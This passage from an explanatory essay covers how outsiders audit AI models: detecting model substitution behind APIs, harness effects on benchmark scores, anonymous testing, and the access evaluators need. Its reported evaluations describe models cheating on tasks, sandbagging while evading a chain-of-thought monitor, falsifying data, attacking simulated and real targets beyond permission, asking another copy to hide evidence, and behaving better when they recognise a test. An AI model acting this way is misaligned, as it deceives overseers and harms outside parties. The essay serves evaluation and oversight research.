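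Auditors can also buy fewer answers. *DiFR* (2025) summarises a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. The test then ranks the API's answer among the local ones by probability. If both sources run the same model, every rank should be equally common. Asking each question only once probably also makes the audit harder for a provider to notice.

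Distinguishing a swapped model from an ordinary change of settings is a harder problem. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested an audit on both kinds of change.

| What changed behind the API | Audit's estimate of the share of requests diverted to another model | How often it raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature | 4% | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 11% | 30% |
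| Temperature of zero | 30% | 60% |
| Different reasoning effort | 14% | 61% |
| A different model | 53% | 78% |

The audit responded far more strongly to a different model than to a small change in temperature. But it missed more than a fifth of complete substitutions, and it flagged changes in reasoning effort alone nearly as often as it flagged substitutions. The paper treats a change in effort as an honest adjustment, though a customer who paid for high effort and received low effort would probably disagree.

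By October 2026 the measurements had improved. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports an audit that stayed within its permitted false-alarm rate on 26 honest services and could detect a provider sending 10% of requests to another model. The audit needed a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes of local computing to score the answers.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) gives the less optimistic assessment that audits based only on a model's answers often work poorly against realistic substitution. Both papers could be right, because a cheap audit should catch a provider that diverts requests at random, but a provider that recognises the audit could answer those requests with the genuine model. Volkswagen's software similarly cleaned the exhaust only during the official test.

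### Version names and Anthropic's faults

Even an honest provider replaces its models. A model name that includes a date, such as gpt-4-0613 in Epoch AI's results, should always refer to the same version, but a provider can switch an undated name to a newer one. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet for which Anthropic claimed 65% was a new version, released in October 2024 under the existing name. Western Digital similarly changed the flash in the Blue SN550 and kept the name, but an API customer can receive the new version without making another purchase.

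An evaluator should test a dated version where one exists, and publish its full name and the date of the test. If most customers use the undated name, the evaluator should also regularly retest the model served under that name. Providers eventually withdraw dated versions, and after that nobody outside the company can repeat a test of a closed model.

A dated model name fixes the weights but not the serving configuration, and a fault in that configuration can be hard to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. From 5 August, the company sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. The second fault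 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. An outside benchmark probably would not have detected it either. If a fault affects 16% of requests and lowers accuracy on those by ten points, the average score falls by 1.6 points, which is less than the chance error of a single run of GPQA Diamond. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the average falls by less than a point even if every affected answer is wrong.

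The place of purchase also mattered. The routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, which also sells Claude, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's. An evaluator who had bought access through Amazon could have published an accurate result that didn't apply to Anthropic's direct customers.

Anthropic's system also tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server. A tester could therefore get mostly good or mostly bad responses, much as three televisions from one shelf may come from the same batch. Spreading a test over several accounts, days and sellers would make the results more representative.

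Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in its account suggests these faults were deliberate. Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's claim, but they can measure whether quality changes over time. Anthropic promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems its customers use.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

The evaluator's own software can affect a score more than the choice of sample does. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve every game. A harness is the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves.

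ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all providers and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

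| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

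Astra's best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, came on the same day but at different levels of effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is still 36 points. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance.

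A customer who wants to compare Astra with another company's model needs the Standard result, because both models get the same help in that test. The Provider Adapter result is a better guide for a customer who plans to build a product on OpenAI's API and use its features. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that the official harness understated what its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do. ARC Prize's results for Astra support the view that the API's features matter a great deal.

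Scores from different harnesses are not directly comparable. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

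Other tests show smaller effects. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold changed scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also found a fault that a customer could easily overlook. When it used gpt-oss on Amazon's service through the intermediary OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting didn't get through, so all three levels performed the same.

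At retail prices, ARC Prize's twelve runs in the table cost about $358,500, and each exceeded the $10,000 limit in its testing policy. ARC Prize accepts API credits from sponsors, including AI companies, so it may not have paid the full amount. It discloses this support and says that sponsors have no influence over the tests. A smaller evaluator that needed credits to afford such a run would depend on the developer much as a reviewer depends on review units, even though it used the public API.

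### Whether an evaluator can stay anonymous

Artificial Analysis tries to work like Consumer Reports' secret shoppers. Its co-founder George Cameron described a "mystery shopper policy" on the podcast Latent Space. The company registers accounts outside its own internet domain and runs tests from them anonymously. It tells the AI companies that it does this, which should discourage cheating because they can't tell which customer is the tester.

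According to its method page, Artificial Analysis uses anonymous accounts, accounts with credits, and keys that providers issue specifically for benchmarking. When the main account isn't anonymous, it sets up an anonymous one as well and checks for signs of manipulation. Its terms forbid providers to recognise its traffic and treat it differently, for example by giving it faster hardware or a less compressed model. If Artificial Analysis suspects a breach, it can retest through an ordinary account, remove the provider from its rankings and say publicly what happened.

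Artificial Analysis compares the accounts by sending them identical requests, so the results would match even if a provider recognised the requests and gave both accounts the same special treatment. Its speed tests make this harder by drawing new prompts from a large pool for every run. Published benchmarks are much easier to recognise, since a provider can store the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and watch for them.

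Giving each account different questions would avoid the problem but require more questions. If a provider's special treatment raised a model's score from 65% to 70%, an evaluator would need about 1,400 questions per account to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Keeping test questions private conflicts with testing anonymously. The provider receives every question and could later use its logs to train the next model to score better. ARC Prize therefore requires providers to agree not to retain its data, so they know who is testing them. It still calls these questions "semi-private" because some may leak over time. Epoch AI points out that developers' own APIs often offer weaker data guarantees than other hosts, so evaluators with private questions may avoid the service that would make the best reference.

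An evaluator could run its valuable questions under a data agreement, then send similar but disposable questions from an anonymous account. If the model did much better on the first set, the evaluator would have reason to suspect special treatment or a leak. The two sets would have to be equally hard, which the evaluator could check by trying both on an open-weight model that it runs itself.

Identity checks could end anonymous testing. An API provider that asks for identity documents learns the evaluator's name before the first question and can take it into account in every answer, whereas a car dealer learns Consumer Reports' name too late to swap the car. The evaluator could recruit private customers to buy access, but sharing an account may break the provider's terms. Buying from a reseller would also hide the evaluator's name, but *KBF* suggests that the reseller may not be supplying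 the genuine model.

An API provider can also set conditions on how customers use the model and close the account of anyone who breaks them. This matters most for tests of refusals, because a researcher who sends hundreds of malicious requests looks much like a criminal. When Nvidia withheld graphics cards, reviewers could still buy them in shops, but a researcher who loses an account may have no other legitimate way to reach a closed model. The threat of losing it could be enough to make testers leave out the most revealing questions. CAISI did not face this risk in its jailbreaking tests of DeepSeek's models because it ran them on downloaded weights.

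Some researchers have proposed a legal safe harbour, which would protect people who test models in good faith from lawsuits and, in some versions, from losing their accounts. Providers can reasonably object that real attackers would claim to be researchers. Requiring researchers to register would deal with this, but would also reveal who they are. A better rule for anonymous testing would be to judge testers' conduct afterwards. A suspended tester could then identify itself, show that it had followed the rules and get its account back. The suspension would interrupt the test, but the provider couldn't have prepared for the test in advance.

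### When the model itself recognises the test

Anonymity hides the tester from the provider, but a model may detect a test from the questions alone. A multiple-choice question with a strict answer format looks like an exam, and a scenario with an invented company and an obvious temptation to misbehave may look like a safety test. If the model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, testing through an anonymous account won't correct the result. Downloading the weights won't correct it by itself, because every copy has the same tendency, just as every affected Volkswagen had the same software. A model could pick up this tendency in training without anyone intending it.

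The remedy also resembles the test that exposed Volkswagen. An evaluator can put the same request into an exam-like prompt and into one that resembles real work, such as a long email thread with irrelevant details and spelling mistakes, and compare the answers. Open weights help because the evaluator can run thousands of variations without showing them to the developer or risking an account suspension.

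A difference between the model's answers to the exam and realistic versions of a prompt would not prove that it had recognised a test, because wording also affects answers for other reasons. When Epoch AI changed only the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much. The evaluator would need many pairs of prompts in which the realistic version is no harder than the exam version. If the model consistently refused harmful requests in the exam versions but complied in the realistic ones, its score on the published safety test would be a poor guide to what customers can get it to do.

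## AI tests that need the developer's cooperation

An evaluator who suspects that a model has recognised a test can look for signs of this in its chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's customers normally see only a summary of that working. AI companies don't usually sell the full text to the public, so an evaluator who needs it has to ask the developer for access.

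### What the public API leaves out

| What the evaluator needs | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A model before its release | Whether the developer should release it, or add safeguards first |
| A model that only the company uses | What it could do, or has done, inside the company |
| A version without safety filters and refusals | How much it would help someone who got past them |
| The full chain of thought | Whether it recognised the test, and whether it broke a rule knowingly |
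| Information about training | Whether it had practised on the test questions, and what behaviour its training rewarded |
| The weights | What it can do but doesn't show, and how easily someone could retrain it to cause harm |

A customer can't test a model until it goes on sale. If the model could help someone carry out a serious attack, that person can start using it on the first day, so a warning a month later may be too late. A company may also use a model internally long before selling it.

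Refusals can hide much of what a model knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests, reports that Astra correctly answered 63% of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, which is below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. But Astra refused many of the questions, and if every refusal counts as a correct answer, its score is 90%. A customer could establish only that the true figure is probably between 63% and 90%.

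### The case for deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a customer's access is too limited for a serious audit. A customer has black-box access, which only allows sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which a model picks its next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it further. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

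They argue that an auditor can prove a model is able to give a harmful answer by getting one, but that getting none proves little because there are far too many possible questions to try them all.

White-box methods make the search faster. Suppose an image consists of *d* numbers, and *f*(*x*) measures how close a model is to misreading the image *x*. An auditor without the weights can find the most damaging change by altering one number at a time by a small amount *h*:

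$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+h e_i)-f(x)}{h}$$

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> means that only the *i*-th number changes. The method takes *d* + 1 queries, or 150,529 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An auditor who has the weights gets all the values from one forward and one backward pass through the model.

White-box access is less of an advantage with language models, because nobody can alter a word by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. They also note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, using an open one. They count this as a success for white-box methods, since the researchers needed the open model's weights. But it also means a tester without the developer's cooperation can sometimes use an open model as a substitute.

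White-box access might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor could train a simple program to predict from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program failed, the model would be unlikely to pander to either side. This is sound in principle, but a capable model's activations will almost certainly encode what the user has just said, and finding that they do would not show that the model panders.

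Fine-tuning seems more useful in practice. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and further training on a few harmful examples can make it accessible again. An auditor who tries this learns what a thief could do with stolen weights. Outside-the-box information, such as what the company has already tested, helps an auditor decide where else to look.

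Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should state what access they had, and that audits requiring more scrutiny need deeper access. They warn that a shallow audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box access. It calls this access the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it works with any kind of model and reduces some of the risks of deeper access. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong if a model can recognise a test. The two papers are otherwise compatible, since both allow for deeper access where the stakes justify it.

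### How the argument has held up

As far as the public knew when Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of leading models had involved black-box access and limited documents. They expected developers to go on restricting access unless the law required more. By 2026 OpenAI was giving evaluators considerably more access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra without its refusals on biological topics. Four private firms that looked for ways round Astra's safeguards could see which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. OpenAI says this let them probe weak points far more systematically than ordinary customers could.

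So the paper was too pessimistic about grey-box access. It was more accurate about white-box access, because OpenAI doesn't mention weights or activations when describing what these evaluators received.

The full chain of thought partly makes up for this by showing the model's reasoning without revealing the weights, but it is an incomplete record. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought.

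OpenAI's own tests suggest that the chain of thought is becoming a less reliable record of a model's reasoning. In one test, the company told Astra to underperform on purpose and to hide this from a monitor that read its chain of thought. The monitor caught Astra less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought, and is considering monitoring activations instead. Outside evaluators will need the deeper access that Casper and colleagues asked for if they are to monitor activations too.

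### Two evaluations of 2026

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September.

| | AISI on GPT-6 Astra | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Before release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off | Final version, and a "railfree" one |
| Chain of thought | Full | Full |
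| Other information | None mentioned in OpenAI's summary | Set-up guide, answers to a questionnaire, internal incidents and test scores |
| Length of access | "Limited", with no figure | Not stated |
| Publication | Summary in OpenAI's system card, then AISI's own post | METR's own post, after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it |

A cyber classifier is a filter for requests or answers that could help with hacking. A railfree version presumably lacks the usual refusals, since OpenAI uses the word that way in the Astra card.

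#### What AISI found

AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything that Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the rules excluded the internet more clearly, this fell to 2 of 500.

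A customer could hardly have found this, because the public version's filters would probably have interfered with the exercise. The chain of thought also showed that, in a set of runs AISI chose as likely to show the behaviour, Astra had not simply overlooked the rules, because it always considered what they allowed. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, including some it had recognised as automated.

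Astra also often considered that the exercise might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the target is fake, the 12% figure is much weaker evidence of real danger. When Astra was released, AISI had not settled this question and was running further experiments. It noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before breaking the rules.

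AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks, so an evaluator relying on the ordinary API would have struggled even to begin investigating the question.

AISI also measured how well Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol had the same rate on problems that take under 4 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can solve harder problems without written reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI said it had no plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, so ARC Prize's results for Astra with no reasoning effort may also describe a setting that customers could not buy.

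OpenAI published the first account of AISI's work in its system card on 3 September. AISI reported in a post on 28 September that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. TNW gave the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, presumably from different runs than those in the card. OpenAI's summary did not compare Astra with earlier models on this test, though the card's overview called Astra better aligned than Sol. The omission may be innocent, since the test was new and AISI may not have finished the comparison in time. But readers learned of the comparison only because AISI could publish its own account.

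#### What METR found

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, meaning how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

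| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends partly on the developer's figures.

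A customer with METR's tasks could have discovered much of the cheating by checking the submitted work, but could not have learned about the incidents inside OpenAI, which included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, because a company that catches clumsy misbehaviour would probably catch worse behaviour too. This inference is plausible for tendencies that show up in the same way, but weaker for a model that hides them well. METR acknowledges this and says it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since training could have taught the model to avoid detection. To tell whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection, an evaluator would need to see how the company had removed the bad behaviour. METR says this requires deep access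 to internal systems, which a normal pre-release test does not provide.

### What dependence costs

The developer decides how long an evaluator can test a model. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025. A year later, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It had fast access with a visible chain of thought on only two of those days.

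In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Fast access mattered because a test of only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing behaviour as rare as Astra's. But more runs could not show whether Astra behaved well because it had noticed the test. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples. Apollo said that, given this and the short testing period, the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

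The developer also determines which comparisons are possible. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared how often Astra and the older GPT-5.5 mentioned being tested. AISI ran out of time to test whether Astra could evade monitoring while carrying out tasks.

Evaluators who want to test the next model have a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, as reviewers do with Nvidia. METR's confidentiality agreement with OpenAI also required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve the post. The two sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information.

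METR published an unflattering account of Sol, which is some evidence that the arrangement left it free to criticise. METR supports this kind of evaluation as a step forward, but says the public should not treat it as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

### Whether the tested version is the released one

METR says that it tested the final version of Sol, but its post does not describe any independent check of this. OpenAI describes the version of Astra that Apollo tested as representative of the final one. A written confirmation of the kind that Arena requires would still depend on the company's honesty.

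An evaluator can catch large changes by repeating some tests through the public API after release and comparing the results. If a model broke the rules in 12% of 500 runs before release, another 500 runs would have about an 80% chance of revealing a rise to 19%, but would usually miss a rise to 14%. The evaluator could also save the model's answers to ordinary questions and apply the statistical tests for checking a model's identity. Neither method works well if the public version's filters block the relevant questions.

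A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, could show whether two sets of weights are identical. The developer could publish the hash without revealing the weights. An independent party would still have to check on the developer's servers that the model answering customers has the same hash.

A version without filters deliberately differs from the product. It shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed, so an evaluator also has to test the safeguards. SecureBio ran both kinds of test. With safeguards on, Astra refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66% for Sol, and answered 95% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

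### Why developers limit access

A developer's most obvious concern is theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the product without paying to develop it, and can remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues warn that someone with only partial access might be able to reconstruct the model from certain combinations of weights and activations. A rival could learn from the full chain of thought, and attackers could use a detailed description of the filters to get past them.

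Casper and colleagues think that developers can manage these risks. An auditor could run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. Outside AI, the International Atomic Energy Agency already employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors routinely handle secrets under confidentiality rules. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure enough is an unsolved problem. They also suggest that companies may want secrecy because a thorough audit could embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits.

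In July 2026 AISI's own testing exposed a danger that the paper had not addressed. AISI was running cyber tests with live internet access and the developers' classifiers turned off, a combination it says is not available to the public. On 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system. AISI later reported that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

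The incident strengthens the case for caution about who receives an unfiltered model and where they run it. But it is a poor argument for keeping such tests in-house, because OpenAI's own agents had attacked the company Hugging Face the same month. Simulating the outside world, as AISI did with Astra, avoids most of the danger but makes it easier for a model to recognise the test. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made after the incident and said that work remained.

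### Access without goodwill

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents do not show whether it has met its duties, or if the Commission is investigating risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

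Under the European Commission's power to evaluate models in the EU AI Act, an evaluator would not have to rely on the developer's goodwill. However, the Commission still has to ask the developer for an unfiltered model, so the developer knows about the test and supplies the sample. A refrigerator inspector, by comparison, can buy a refrigerator under a cover identity. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not apply to models a company uses only internally. Organisations such as METR also get no access under this power unless the Commission appoints them.

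A law could instead require companies to hire outside auditors, as it does for company accounts. Casper and colleagues note that American financial auditors must follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest. Such a law would make audits regular, which Article 92 does not. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays still has a reason to please it, so the law would also have to specify what the auditor may see and publish.

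Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could see the most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could examine models before release, follow internal incidents as they happen and check that the weights they tested are the ones customers use. They could also investigate METR's question of how a company had removed a model's bad behaviour. There is some precedent, since AISI has tested the internal monitors of leading AI companies.

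These pledges are voluntary, so a company could withdraw access when it became inconvenient. Evaluators who spend months working with a company's staff may also become reluctant to criticise them. A contract could reduce both problems by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and letting the evaluators choose what to inspect. It could also give the company a short time to remove trade secrets from a report, but no right to block the report's conclusions about risk. OpenAI had that right in its agreement with METR.
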